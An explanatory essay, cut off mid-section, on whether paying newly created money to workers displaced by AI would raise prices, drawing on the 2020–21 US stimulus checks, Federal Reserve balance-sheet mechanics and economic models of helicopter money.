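# What the post-2020 inflation surge teaches about money-financed transfers in an AI economy

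## The pandemic payments, the inflation that followed and the question for AI

In 2026 Elon Musk and others proposed that the US government send checks, funded with newly created money, to people who lose their work to artificial intelligence. Musk calls this universal high income because the payments would be well above subsistence, and he argues that AI and robots will produce enough to keep prices down. Economists call this kind of payment a money-financed transfer, or helicopter money, after a 1969 thought experiment in which Milton Friedman imagined a helicopter dropping banknotes.

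The closest the United States has come to money-financed transfers was in 2020 and 2021, when the federal government sent three rounds of checks to most households while the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, bought government debt on a huge scale. By June 2022 consumer prices were 9.1% higher than a year earlier, the fastest rise in forty years. Economists still dispute how much of that rise the checks caused, and the answer would help predict the effects of permanent payments.

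### Transfers, deficits and money

A transfer is a payment for which the government gets no goods or work in return, such as a pension, an unemployment benefit or a stimulus check. When a government spends more than it collects in a year, it normally covers the difference, called the deficit, by selling bonds to investors, who expect repayment with interest. In a money-financed transfer, the central bank instead creates the money and never withdraws it.

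"Money" here can mean the monetary base or broad money. The monetary base, which the central bank issues, is currency plus the reserves that commercial banks keep on deposit there. Broad money, measured in the United States as M2, is what households and firms can easily spend, namely currency, bank deposits and similar balances. The two totals can move very differently because households don't hold reserves and most of M2 consists of claims on ordinary banks. When the Treasury pays $1,400 into someone's bank account, both totals rise at first, because the customer's deposits and the bank's reserves each increase by that amount. Whether the increases last depends on how the Treasury raises the $1,400.

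### The three rounds of checks

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, sent the checks and describes their terms in *Coronavirus Aid, Relief and Economic Security Act (CARES Act) statistics*. Legally, each check was an advance payment of a tax credit.

| | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | CARES Act | Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021 | American Rescue Plan Act |
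| Date of law | March 27, 2020 | December 27, 2020 | March 11, 2021 |
| Per adult | $1,200 | $600 | $1,400 |
| Per dependent | $500, under 17 only | $600, under 17 only | $1,400, any age |
| Income at which a single adult's check began to shrink | $75,000 | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Income at which a single adult without dependents got nothing | $99,000 | $87,000 | $80,000 |
| Estimated cost | $292 billion | $164 billion | about $411 billion |

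A married couple with two young children and an income below $150,000 qualified for three payments of $3,400, $2,400 and $5,600, a total of $11,400 in about a year. In the first two rounds, the payment shrank by $5 for every $100 of income above the threshold. Congress made the third round larger but phased it out much faster, so a single adult's $1,400 fell to zero over a $5,000 range of income.

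There was no such limit at the bottom of the income scale. The credit was refundable, so people who owed no tax still qualified for the full amount. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, notes in *Stimulus Checks* (2022) that nobody needed earnings to qualify, and it counts around 165 million Americans who received payments. In these respects the checks resemble a universal income more than most American benefits do. The main exclusions were nonresident aliens and people whom another taxpayer could claim as a dependent. In the first two rounds, therefore, nobody received money for a 19-year-old student whose parents claimed them on their tax return. For the third round, according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress extended the supplement to older children and adult dependents.

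The cost figures for the first two rounds are Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates. *What to Know About All Three Rounds of Coronavirus Stimulus Checks*, published by the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, a group concerned with federal debt, cites them. The figure for the third round comes from subtracting those two estimates from $867 billion, which is the estimate for all three rounds by Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, cited by the Tax Foundation, a tax policy think tank. Actual payments were a little lower. By the end of 2021 the IRS had sent more than 476 million payments worth $814 billion, and people who had missed a payment could still claim the credit on a tax return.

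The timing of the payments matters as much as their total. The second and third laws came 74 days apart and account for two thirds of the estimated cost. In *Breaking Down $800 Billion in Economic Impact Payments*, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a budget watchdog, put the sum paid by early June 2021 at over $800 billion. Nearly all the money had therefore reached households a year before inflation peaked.

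### The rest of the $5 trillion

The checks made up only about a sixth of federal pandemic support. The New York Times article *Where $5 Trillion in Pandemic Stimulus Money Went*, reposted by Coinbits, lists $1.8 trillion for individuals and families, $1.7 trillion for businesses, $745 billion for state and local governments, $482 billion for health care and $288 billion for everything else.

Unemployment benefits accounted for nearly $700 billion of the $1.8 trillion. From March to July 2020 they included $600 a week on top of the ordinary benefit. Congress kept renewing the emergency programs. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Budgetary Effects of Major Laws Enacted* (2021), the December 2020 law added 11 weeks of benefits for people on Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, the program for workers whom regular unemployment insurance did not cover.

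The child tax credit was a much smaller item. The American Rescue Plan raised the credit for one year, and from July to December 2021 the IRS paid families half of their expected credit in monthly installments. These payments reached the families of about 84% of American children. GAO puts the checks and installments together at $931 billion. Subtracting the $814 billion in checks leaves about $100 billion for the installments, which is only a rough figure because the two totals come from separate counts.

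The Paycheck Protection Program was the largest of the programs for businesses. It offered small firms loans to keep workers on the payroll and forgave most of them. The program totaled $798.7 billion, spread over 11.7 million businesses, according to the federal pandemic oversight site's page *Data & Interactive Tools*. That is almost exactly as much as the checks, though the part that reached households came as wages.

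Unemployment benefits replaced income that people had lost, while the checks went to most households whether they had lost anything or not. State aid passed through public budgets, some of it over years. CBO expected these differences to affect spending. In *The Effects of Pandemic-Related Legislation on Output*, it examined the four laws of March and April 2020, which together added $2.6 trillion to deficits, and estimated how much each dollar would add to economic output through fiscal year 2023. It estimated 88 cents for direct aid to states and localities, 67 cents for the enhanced unemployment benefits, 60 cents for the checks and 36 cents for the Paycheck Protection Program. CBO called these estimates considerably uncertain, and it made them before the second and third rounds of checks existed. Still, they suggest that an estimate of what "the stimulus" did to prices should not be read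 as an estimate of what the checks did.

### Inflation from 2020 to 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures American inflation with the consumer price index, which tracks the cost of what urban households buy. The headline figure is usually the percentage change in the index over 12 months.

Inflation was 0.3% in April 2020, when the first checks went out, and reached a low of 0.1% in May. Gasoline then cost a third less than a year before. Inflation was still 1.7% in February 2021, after two rounds of checks. It then climbed quickly to 4.2% in April, 5.4% in June, 7.0% in December and 9.1% in June 2022.

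Part of the jump in 12-month inflation in the spring of 2021 came from comparing prices with those of a year earlier, when much of the country had shut down. Over the two years to April 2021, prices rose about 4.5%, or slightly more than 2% a year. The shutdown comparison does not explain the later figures, because the 9.1% rate in June 2022 came on top of a 5.4% rate in June 2021.

Goods prices accelerated first, and services prices followed. Excluding food and energy, both were rising at 1.3% a year in February 2021. A year later, goods inflation had reached 12.3% and services inflation 4.4%. By February 2023, goods inflation had fallen to 1.0% and services inflation had risen to 7.3%.

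The overall rate fell to 3.0% in June 2023 and 2.4% in September 2024, and was 2.7% in December 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) release for that month. The war in the Middle East then brought a new energy shock. American energy prices rose 10.9% in March 2026 alone, and by May the Bureau was reporting inflation of 4.2%. The latest 12-month rate, for September 2026, is 3.7%, according to CBS News's *September CPI report shows inflation accelerated to 3.7% as energy costs soared* (2026).

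There is no twelve-month inflation rate for October 2026, because a lapse in government funding stopped the Bureau of Labor Statistics from collecting prices in October 2025. The Bureau found that prices rose 0.4% during October 2026, after seasonal adjustment. Combining the unadjusted index with September's twelve-month rate gives an increase of about 3.9% over the thirteen months to October 2026.

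Europe had a similar surge with a higher peak. Inflation reached 10.6% in the euro area and 11.1% in the United Kingdom, both in October 2022. Governments there had mostly subsidized wages during the lockdowns and had not sent general checks to households. But higher natural gas prices also hurt Europe much more after Russia invaded Ukraine, so comparing the peaks shows little about how the checks affected inflation.

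The 2026 figures again look similar. In *Annual inflation up to 4.0% in the euro area* (2026), Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, put October inflation at 4.0%, up from 2.1% a year earlier. Energy contributed nearly half of the 4.0%. Eurostat's first estimate for November is 3.7%, or 2.4% excluding energy, food, alcohol and tobacco, according to Xinhua's *Eurozone inflation falls to 3.7 pct in November* (2026) and Euronews' *Eurozone inflation drops to 3.7%* (2026). The 2.4% rate is the same as in February, before the war. British inflation was 3.6% in October, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Consumer price inflation, UK* (2026), and motor fuels pushed it up the most.

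### The price level and inflation

Inflation, the rate at which prices rise, fell after mid-2022, but the price level kept rising. Compounding the American inflation rates for 2021, 2022 and 2023 gives a total rise of about 18%, compared with about 6% if inflation had been at the Federal Reserve's 2% target. Nothing since has reversed that difference. Prices rose 22.0% over the five years to October 2026, or roughly 4% a year, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics release.

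One-time and continuing spending affect these two quantities differently. Suppose a small economy produces 100 baskets of goods a year, and people hold $10,000 and spend all of it once a year, so a basket costs $100. The government then creates $500 and hands it out. The next year, people spend $10,500 on another 100 baskets, and the price rises to $105. The sellers receive the extra $500 and spend it the following year, so the price stays at $105.

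Suppose instead that the government makes the payment every year, either as a flat $500 or as a sum that rises with prices.

| Year | One payment of $500 | $500 every year | $500, rising with prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | $105 (inflation 5%) | $105 (5%) | $105 (5%) |
| 2 | $105 (0%) | $110 (4.8%) | $110.25 (5%) |
| 3 | $105 (0%) | $115 (4.5%) | $115.76 (5%) |

With the single payment, inflation lasts one year and the price level stays permanently higher. With the flat yearly payment, inflation fades slowly because each new $500 is smaller relative to the money already in circulation. The $500 buys 4.8 baskets in the first year but only 3.3 in the tenth. To preserve recipients' purchasing power, the government has to raise the payment as prices rise, and then inflation never fades.

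Actual prices take more than a year to adjust. Landlords reset rents when leases end, and firms change prices and wages at intervals, so even a single burst of payments can produce two or three years of high inflation. US inflation after 2020 fits that pattern, with several bursts of payments close together and then none. But inflation could also have fallen because supply recovered or interest rates rose, so its path alone cannot establish the cause.

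A permanent income paid in new money belongs in the right-hand column of the table, unless production grows. If the small economy produced 105 baskets in the first year, the price would stay at $100 despite the payment. Musk's proposal depends on such growth. Production would have to keep pace with the new money every year for as long as the payments continued.

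## How a transfer is paid for with new money

The Treasury keeps its cash in the Treasury General Account, its checking account at the Federal Reserve (the Fed). Suppose it sends $1,400 to Ana. The Fed takes $1,400 off the Treasury's balance and adds it to the reserves of Ana's bank, and the bank adds $1,400 to her deposit.

Those steps are the same however the Treasury gets the $1,400 into its account. It can use taxes, bonds that the public keeps, bonds that the Fed buys and holds for a while, or new money that the Fed never takes back.

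### One check under four kinds of financing

Suppose Congress raises the taxes of another person, Ben, by $1,400. His bank deducts the money from his deposit, and the Fed moves the same amount from the bank's reserves to the Treasury's account. When the Treasury pays Ana the $1,400, the reserves return to the banks and her deposit rises by that amount. Total deposits and total reserves are then the same as before the tax.

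If Ben buys a $1,400 Treasury bond instead, deposits and reserves move in the same way, but Ben receives a bond. The public ends up with the same deposits as before plus $1,400 in bonds, and the Treasury owes Ben $1,400 plus interest.

The result changes if a bank buys the bond. Fed economists Castro, Cavallo and Zarutskie (2022) trace the steps in their note *Understanding Bank Deposit Growth during the COVID-19 Pandemic*. The bank pays from its reserves, which return to the banking system when the Treasury pays Ana. Ana gains a deposit and nobody else loses one, so broad money rises by $1,400 even though the Fed has created no money.

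The Fed can also buy Ben's bond. It buys Treasury bonds in the market, not from the Treasury. It pays by creating $1,400 of reserves for Ben's bank, which credits his account. Ben has his money back, Ana has $1,400 and the Fed has the bond. The Fed can undo this later by selling the bond. The buyer pays with a deposit, and the Fed cancels the matching reserves. Or the Fed can let the bond mature without buying another, which central bankers call run-off. The Treasury must then repay the Fed, and unless it raises taxes, it gets the $1,400 by selling a new bond to somebody else. Deposits fall, and the public holds a bond in place of the money.

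Under a money-financed transfer, the Fed credits the Treasury's account and never requires repayment. The Fed's books still have to balance, so a paper on helicopter money from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests imagining that the Fed receives a bond that never matures and pays no interest. The bond has a book value of $1,400 but a market value of zero. Ana's deposit and her bank's reserves both rise by $1,400 and stay there.

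The table gives the change in each total from before the transfer, assuming that households and not banks buy any bonds the Treasury sells.

| Financing | Public's bank deposits | Public's Treasury bonds | Bank reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonds that the public keeps | 0 | +$1,400 | 0 |
| Bonds that the Fed buys: day of payment | +$1,400 | 0 | +$1,400 |
| Bonds that the Fed buys: after sale or run-off | 0 | +$1,400 | 0 |
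| Money never withdrawn: day of payment | +$1,400 | 0 | +$1,400 |
| Money never withdrawn: years later | +$1,400 | 0 | +$1,400 |

### Temporary and permanent money on the day of payment

On the day Ana gets her money, neither she nor her bank can tell from her statement whether the Fed plans to withdraw it. The only difference is on the asset side of the Fed's books, which lists either a bond that the Treasury must repay or an entry worth nothing.

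Even that difference can disappear if the Fed replaces every maturing bond forever and returns the interest to the Treasury as part of its profits, because the Treasury then never has to raise the $1,400. Conversely, if the Fed gives the Treasury $1,400 outright and then sells $1,400 of other bonds from its portfolio, the public will hold bonds just as if the Treasury had borrowed. So whether a transfer was money-financed depends on what the Fed does over the following years.

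Cecchetti and Schoenholtz (2016), in *A primer on helicopter money*, doubt that a central bank can credibly promise to leave the money in place. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Fed steered interest rates by controlling the quantity of reserves, and banks held only as many as they needed. An extra $1,400 in reserves would have pushed the market interest rate below the Fed's target. To hold the target, the Fed would have had to sell banks a bond to take the reserves back, leaving the Treasury with an ordinary debt.

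Since then the Fed has supplied far more reserves than banks need and has paid interest on them, so banks are willing to keep the extra $1,400. But this means the government now pays interest on new money. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz treat the Treasury and the central bank as a single borrower. In their account, reserves work like a bond that never matures, with an interest rate that changes with policy. When the Fed buys a ten-year bond with reserves, this combined government swaps a long-term debt for an overnight one.

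### Who bought the pandemic debt

The Treasury paid for the 2020–21 checks by selling bonds. Castro and colleagues calculate that its marketable debt grew by $5.93 trillion over those two years. The Fed's holdings grew by $3.50 trillion, or 59% of the increase. Banks added $776 billion, money market funds $692 billion, state and local governments $652 billion and foreign investors $478 billion. Households sold $743 billion more than they bought, so many savers were in the same position as Ben after the Fed bought his bond.

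The Treasury borrows for all its spending together, and the Fed bought old bonds along with new ones, so nobody can say which of these dollars paid for the checks. If the checks are assigned a proportional share of the Fed's purchases, those purchases matched about $480 billion of the $814 billion that the IRS had paid out by the end of 2021.

The Fed started buying Treasury and mortgage bonds in March 2020, when the markets for both were under severe stress, and it kept buying to hold down borrowing costs. It did not present this as a way to fund the checks. The purchases included $1.24 trillion of mortgage-backed securities, which pass homeowners' payments on to investors, and the money spent on those securities did not finance any federal transfer.

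Borrowing and payment were also less closely timed than in Ana's case, because the Treasury can borrow months before it pays. According to BNP Paribas' *Charts of the Week*, the Treasury later ran down its balance at the Fed to pay for support packages, which added to bank deposits.

### The growth of broad money

M2 rose 40% in two years, from $15.47 trillion in February 2020 (Federal Reserve, *Money Stock Revisions*, 2021) to $21.61 trillion in February 2022 (YCharts, *US M2 Money Supply*). In the year to February 2021 alone it grew 26.9%, well above any rate during the inflations of the 1970s and 1980s (Neely, *The Rise and Fall of M2*, 2023).

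The checks were one of several causes of the growth in M2. M2 rose by $2.4 trillion between February and May 2020, when the IRS had paid only the first round. During those months, companies were drawing on their bank credit lines to build up cash, and the borrowed money appeared as deposits. They later repaid much of it. Banks also bought large amounts of Treasury and mortgage bonds, which created deposits without help from the Fed. By the end of 2021, deposits at domestic commercial banks had grown by over $4.5 trillion, and those banks' reserves had grown by just under $2 trillion.

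Still, the 2008–15 period suggests that payments to households mattered a great deal. The Fed also bought bonds on a huge scale in those years, a policy called quantitative easing, and the monetary base soared. Neely points out that neither M2 nor inflation behaved unusually, because banks had in effect swapped bonds for reserves and kept the reserves. In 2020 and 2021, the government was also sending money to people like Ana. The FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, attributes part of the unprecedented deposit growth of those two years to federal support programs, which it says consisted mainly of direct payments to households and businesses. Household deposits rose by $3.8 trillion over the two years, out of a total increase of $5.5 trillion.

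The 40% figure overstates how much of the new money was pushing up prices. In *Where is the money going?*, on his blog The Money Illusion, the economist Scott Sumner argues that most of the increase was absorbed because people wanted to hold more money. Interest rates had fallen close to zero, so people gave up almost no interest by leaving savings in the bank. The later data fit this argument. M2 peaked at $21.72 trillion in the spring of 2022 and then, as rates rose, fell year over year for the first time since at least 1959.

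By December 2024, M2 was $21.53 trillion. If it had kept growing at its 2019 rate of 6.7% a year, it would have reached about $21.2 trillion. A single year is a weak basis for a trend, but on this comparison nearly all the excess was gone within five years, because M2 shrank and then grew slowly while the economy caught up. M2 has since returned to ordinary growth, rising 5.6% over the year to June 2026, according to FRED's *M2* (2026).

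### How much money the Fed withdrew

The Fed's balance sheet grew by $4.8 trillion between March 2020 and May 2022, to $8.9 trillion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fed's Balance Sheet and Quantitative Tightening* (2024). The Fed then began to let bonds mature without replacing all of them, and its securities holdings fell by $2.2 trillion between June 2022 and October 2025, according to its review of balance sheet developments (Federal Reserve, 2026). This decline was a little under half of the $4.7 trillion of Treasury and mortgage bonds it added in 2020 and 2021.

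In December 2025 the Fed's policy committee judged that reserves had fallen far enough, and the Fed started buying short-term Treasury debt to keep them from falling further. By September 9, 2026, its Treasury holdings were $351 billion higher than a year earlier, according to the Federal Reserve's *Factors Affecting Reserve Balances of Depository Institutions* (2026).

The monetary base, which is currency plus reserves, was about $5.48 trillion that week. It had been $3.45 trillion in February 2020 and $5.45 trillion in February 2021, so the run-off returned it to roughly its level just before the third round of checks. About $2.0 trillion of the increase since February 2020 remains, with $1.3 trillion in reserves and $0.7 trillion in currency.

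Some of this growth would have happened anyway, since a larger economy uses more money. The Fed's total assets were about 19% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the country's annual output, before the pandemic ($4.2 trillion in a $22 trillion economy) and 21% in March 2026. By that measure, the expansion has nearly gone. But GDP in dollars grew partly because prices rose, and to the extent that the new money caused those price rises, it made the expansion look smaller relative to GDP.

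The Fed is unlikely to withdraw much more money soon. *Fed's policy committee to weigh balance sheet issues early next year* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the Fed has found that further cuts to its holdings risk turmoil in the short-term lending markets. To cut further, it would have to change how it controls interest rates, and regulators would have to let banks hold less emergency cash. Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chair in May 2026, still wants smaller holdings. In July he said that a balance sheet this big "borders on fiscal policy", according to *Fed's Warsh says any balance sheet policy change won't be a surprise* (Derby, 2026). A task force should send its recommendations to the policy committee early in 2027.

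### What the new money cost the Fed

Suppose the bond behind Ana's check pays 1.5% a year. The Fed earns about $21 a year on the $1,400 while it pays banks almost nothing on reserves. If it raises the rate on reserves to 5% to fight inflation, it pays banks $70 a year and loses $49 a year until the bond matures or the rate falls. If the Fed had received Cato's worthless bond instead, it would have no income to offset the $70.

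The same thing happened to the Fed on a large scale. It sent the Treasury $109 billion in 2021 and $76 billion in 2022, according to AllMind's *Fed reports narrowing $19.6 billion loss for operations in 2025*. From September 2022 its interest costs exceeded its interest income, and in 2024 it paid $226.8 billion in interest and received $158.8 billion. It lost $114.6 billion in 2023, and Bloomberg's *Fed Says Operating Losses Down in 2025 as Interest Expenses Fell* (2026) reports operating losses of $77.6 billion for 2024 and $18.7 billion for 2025.

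The Fed can keep operating at a loss because it pays interest by adding to banks' reserves. It records its losses as a "deferred asset" rather than billing the Treasury, and covers them from later profits before it resumes normal payments to the Treasury. The deferred asset was $243.5 billion at the end of 2025. It had fallen to $235.5 billion by June 30, 2026, after a profit of $14.1 billion in the first half of the year, according to the Fed's quarterly accounts (Federal Reserve, 2026).

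The deferred asset is the item on the Fed's books most like Cato's worthless bond, because the Fed created money and got nothing it could sell in return. But the money went mostly to banks, and the Fed expects to eliminate the entry with future earnings.

Rising rates also lowered the market value of the Fed's bonds. At the end of June 2026 its domestic securities were worth $878 billion less than their book value. Selling all of them at those prices would have brought in about 87 cents per dollar of book value, so sales could not have withdrawn all the money the Fed had created. Holding the bonds until they mature avoids that loss, but the Fed pays interest on the reserves in the meantime.

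### Whether the checks were helicopter money

By the Cato paper's definitions, the Fed's pandemic bond purchases were debt monetization, not helicopter money, because the Fed got ordinary bonds with interest and due dates. The paper calls it debt monetization when a central bank creates money to buy a government bond that promises repayment, and it reserves "helicopter money" for cases in which the central bank gets nothing of value.

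Cecchetti and Schoenholtz use a broader definition. They argue that when interest rates are near zero, helicopter money amounts to a bond-financed transfer combined with quantitative easing. This fairly describes the United States from March 2020 to early 2022. Most households received money from the government, the Fed absorbed most of the debt that the Treasury issued, and the public ended up with trillions of dollars in new deposits. The $2.0 trillion still in the monetary base is another reason to call this helicopter money, particularly as the Fed has stopped trying to remove it.

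The Fed's actions from 2022 are evidence against the view that the pandemic checks were money-financed. The Fed had never promised to leave the money in place, and once inflation rose it withdrew almost half and raised the interest rate on the rest. The remaining reserves are closer to short-term government debt than to Friedman's banknotes. Currency resembles those banknotes because it pays no interest, but banks order it from the Fed when their customers want cash, so its growth is little evidence of how the checks were financed.

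The checks are best described as bond-financed transfers, though for about two years the Fed replaced most of the bonds with money. Those two years are good evidence about a money-financed transfer, because recipients' bank balances were the same as they would have been under one. The evidence from later years is weaker, because the Fed could let its bonds mature and drain the money. If a permanent income were paid in money that is never withdrawn, each payment would add to reserves without giving the Fed a bond it could sell or let mature. The Fed could still sell the bonds it already owns, but after that it could restrain spending only by paying more interest on a growing stock of reserves, and it would have to create still more money to pay that interest.

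## When helicopter money raises spending and prices

Friedman's helicopter thought experiment in *The Optimum Quantity of Money* (1969) is set in a community with fixed resources, where nobody can lend or borrow and the only money is 1,000 one-dollar notes. People hold notes to avoid barter and to meet emergencies. Based on how much currency people hold in practice, Friedman assumed that they want to hold about a tenth of a year's income, or 5.2 weeks' worth. With 1,000 notes, the community's income is then $10,000 a year.

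One day a helicopter drops another $1,000, and everyone is sure that this will never happen again. The average person now holds 10.4 weeks' income in notes, up from 5.2, and tries to spend the surplus. Friedman and Schwartz (1982), in *The General Theoretical Framework*, explain that the community as a whole cannot get rid of the surplus this way, because one person's spending is another's receipt. But the extra spending raises prices. Once prices have doubled, output is the same as before, income is $20,000 a year, and the $2,000 in notes is again worth 5.2 weeks of income.

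This example has no bonds, so it cannot show whether new money raises spending more than borrowing does. It also has no banks and no central bank that could raise interest rates in response. Later economists added these to their models and found that a drop can have a large effect, a small one or none.

### Money that nobody has to repay

Suppose the Treasury borrows to send Ana her $1,400 and will later raise taxes to repay the debt with interest. If Ana expects to pay those taxes herself, she can save the whole $1,400 to meet them, and her spending doesn't change. Economists call this Ricardian equivalence.

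New money can be an exception to this logic. Buiter (2014), in *The Simple Analytics of Helicopter Money*, shows that a permanent helicopter drop always raises demand if three conditions hold. People must get some benefit from money besides interest, such as ease of payment, or they wouldn't hold it when safe bonds pay more. Money must be irredeemable, meaning the issuer never has to exchange it for anything else. And people must accept money in exchange for goods.

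Buiter's argument differs from earlier ones in relying on the fact that money is irredeemable. A British banknote carries a promise to pay the bearer its face value, but the Bank of England will exchange an old £10 note only for a new one or two fives. The note is an asset to its holder but not a debt the state must repay. In Buiter's model, households therefore count money as part of their wealth, while the state only has to keep its bonds from growing without limit. If the state gives households $1,400 in new money and never withdraws it, they are $1,400 richer and no future tax cancels the gain.

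The gain doesn't depend on the interest rate. At 5%, a $1,400 bond would cost taxpayers $70 a year until it was repaid, while money that pays no interest would cost them nothing. If rates stayed at zero forever, the bond would cost no interest either, but the state would still owe $1,400 on the bond and nothing on the money. Buiter concludes that a government with its own currency can raise private demand as far as it likes. He does not model how that extra demand would split between higher output and higher prices.

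He also treats bond purchases that the central bank never reverses as a delayed helicopter drop. These purchases reduce the government's interest payments, so it must eventually cut taxes or spend more. A check today raises demand more, because some of the later tax cuts will go to people not yet born.

### Galí's money-financed tax cut

Galí (2020), in *The effects of a money-financed fiscal stimulus*, follows the extra demand through to output and prices. He treats the Treasury and the central bank as one government, whose budget in each quarter is:

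government purchases + old debt with interest = taxes + new debt + new money

Every item is in real terms, so the last one is the purchasing power of the money the government has just issued, or seigniorage.

The government then cuts taxes by 1% of quarterly output in the first quarter and halves the cut each quarter after that. A transfer of the same size would have the same effect. The cuts add up to 2% of one quarter's output, or 0.5% of a year's, so the stimulus is smaller than "1% of GDP" suggests.

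Galí compares two ways of paying for it. With bonds, the government borrows and later raises taxes until its debt is back at the old level, while the central bank holds inflation at zero. With money, the central bank issues whatever amount keeps real debt exactly where it was:

new money = tax cut + any rise in the real interest cost of existing debt

The monetary base in the model equals a third of a quarter's output, so the first quarter's tax cut alone would require a 3% increase in the base. The actual increase is smaller because inflation reduces the real value of the government's existing debt, which Galí sets at 60% of a year's output. Later the money supply falls somewhat because lower real interest rates reduce the government's interest costs.

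| | Tax cut paid for with bonds | Tax cut paid for with money |
|---|---|---|
| Output in normal times | no change | about 0.5% higher at once |
| Yearly inflation in normal times | no change | about 0.4 points higher at its peak, after four quarters |
| Slump with interest rates at zero | no change | output and inflation fall less than half as far |

The money-financed tax cut raises spending partly by making households richer, as in Buiter's model, and partly by lowering interest rates. The extra money lowers nominal rates, and expected inflation lowers real rates further, so people spend more now. Firms that have not yet changed their prices sell more. Wages rise as firms hire, and firms then raise prices when they are next able to.

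The zeros in the bond column follow from Ricardian equivalence. In Galí's model, households are identical, live forever and can save as much as they like. Taxes are lump sums, so they don't affect the incentive to work, and the government reliably raises them later. Households therefore save the whole tax cut, whatever interest-rate rule the central bank follows.

The Congressional Budget Office expected the first round of checks to raise output even though the Treasury had borrowed the money. Unlike the households in Galí's model, many recipients had bills to pay and little savings, and many will never pay a tax that matches their check. Galí's result that debt-financed transfers have zero effect helps isolate what money financing adds, but it exaggerates how much the method of financing matters.

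The comparison also changes both the financing and the central bank's policy. In the money-financed case, the central bank issues whatever money the budget requires and no longer sets interest rates to control inflation. Some of the difference between the columns therefore comes from the central bank no longer resisting inflation, which could also happen after a bond-financed transfer.

The longer firms take to change their prices, the more the stimulus raises output rather than prices. Galí assumes that 25% of firms can change their prices in any quarter, so the average price lasts a year. If all firms could reprice at once, the price level would jump just enough to cancel the increase in households' wealth, and output would not change, which is Friedman's result.

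Galí warns that repeated use of money financing would probably bias inflation upward and lead people to link contracts to prices or change prices more often, which would weaken the effect on output. The tax cut in his model shrinks to a sixteenth of its original size after a year, as the economy returns to a state with no inflation and no new money. The model does not cover a permanent income, but Galí's warning suggests that such an income would have more of its effect on prices.

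### A drop when interest rates are at zero

Galí also considers a slump in which the neutral interest rate, the real rate at which the economy neither overheats nor slackens, falls to −2% for six quarters. The central bank cuts its rate to zero but cannot go lower, so output and inflation fall. The government cuts taxes by 1% of output for as long as the slump lasts.

Interest rates are already at zero, so the new money cannot push them down during the slump. But the money stays in the economy afterward and keeps rates lower than they would otherwise have been. Households that foresee this spend more during the slump, and prices fall less. Galí compares the effect to forward guidance, a central bank's promise to keep rates low for longer.

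In a slump, the method of payment matters less if the government buys goods and services itself. Bond-financed purchases already work well because the central bank has no reason to raise interest rates to offset them, so financing them with newly created money adds only a little.

The effect of a money-financed transfer in a slump depends on the public believing that the central bank will leave the money in place, which the Fed did not promise to do. In 2020 its interest rate was near zero, much as in the slump Galí models, but by the spring of 2021 inflation was above target and the extra demand was no longer making up for a shortfall in spending.

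### When a drop changes nothing

Reis and Tenreyro (2022), in *Helicopter money*, approach the question from the other side. They count any policy as a drop if it increases the central bank's liabilities and directly raises someone's income after tax. Such a drop has no effect on the economy, they find, when all of these conditions hold:

- People already have as much as they want of the kind of money dropped.
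- The central bank can still keep inflation on target with its interest rate.
- The drop doesn't shift lifetime income from some people to others.

Their model has savers, who plan ahead, and spenders, who use up whatever income they have. Suppose the central bank creates reserves to buy government bonds, and the government gives the proceeds to savers. Banks already have plenty of reserves and earn the market rate on them, so they hold the extra reserves without changing the rates they offer. The savers expect the government to reduce later transfers by the same amount plus interest, so they save the money, and spending and prices don't change.

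**When money is scarce.** If banks hold only the reserves they need, as they did before 2008, extra reserves in the model let them supply more deposits and pay more interest on them, which makes payments cheaper and raises consumption. This channel has mostly disappeared since 2008. People still economize on currency whenever interest rates are above zero, but a drop of currency also lowers interest rates, which makes deposits less profitable, so banks supply fewer of them. Because people now make most payments from deposits, a drop of banknotes might even make payments more costly overall.

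Helicopter money can push inflation off target whether it takes the form of banknotes or reserves. A central bank can raise the rate it pays on reserves, but it pays nothing on banknotes. If it fixes the number of notes in circulation, it can no longer set the interest rate, which has to move until people want to hold all the notes. If the rate falls, inflation follows. Reserves can push inflation off target if the central bank loses money on them and the government refuses to cover the loss, because the central bank may then have to print currency to meet its costs.

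Reis and Tenreyro think the best case for helicopter money may be an economy stuck with zero interest rates and falling prices. Even there, extra cash has no effect by itself, because people already hold all they want when bonds pay no more than cash. The central bank would have to keep controlling the quantity of money afterward. As in Galí's slump, the effect comes from the policy people expect later.

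A household that spends all its income will spend all of a $1,400 transfer. Who bears the loss depends on whose transfers the government later cuts. If it cuts that household's, the original transfer has only moved the household's consumption forward. If it cuts savers' transfers instead, the original transfer has permanently moved resources from savers to spenders. Money given to banks passes to their owners, unless the banks are short of capital.

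The American checks clearly failed the last condition. Many went to people with little savings, and the taxes that eventually cover the debt will not fall on each recipient in proportion to the check. Reis and Tenreyro say that the pandemic policies fit their definition of a helicopter drop only with some stretching, and they attribute the effects to redistribution, both between households and from the future to the present. In February 2022, they thought central banks could still hit their targets. The Fed could have raised rates in 2021, but it waited until March 2022, when inflation was already far above 2%. Reis and Tenreyro's conditions cover what a central bank can do, but a drop also raises prices if the central bank can respond and doesn't.

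Reis and Tenreyro also disagree with Buiter about whether the government can leave the money out forever. They argue that people accept money because they hope to exchange it for goods eventually, so a later "suction" must follow the drop, in which the government withdraws the money or reduces the bonds that the public holds. But with no final date, the government can put this off indefinitely, and they concede that it then arguably never happens.

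Which side is right depends on why people hold money. Buiter's argument is strong for currency, which is useful for payments even if nobody ever redeems it. Banks hold most of today's reserves as an investment and compare them with short-term bonds, which favors Reis and Tenreyro. Buiter also considers money that has lost its special usefulness. He finds that it would have to pay the same interest as bonds, and would then add to people's wealth only if the money stock grew at least as fast as the interest rate in the long run.

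### What interest on reserves does to the cost

Buiter's main model and Galí's both assume that money pays no interest, but the Fed pays interest on reserves. In *Helicopter money* (2016), Claudio Borio of the Bank for International Settlements and Piti Disyatat of the Bank of Thailand's research institute argue that helicopter money offers no free lunch when reserves pay interest. They had made the same case earlier that year with A. Zabai.

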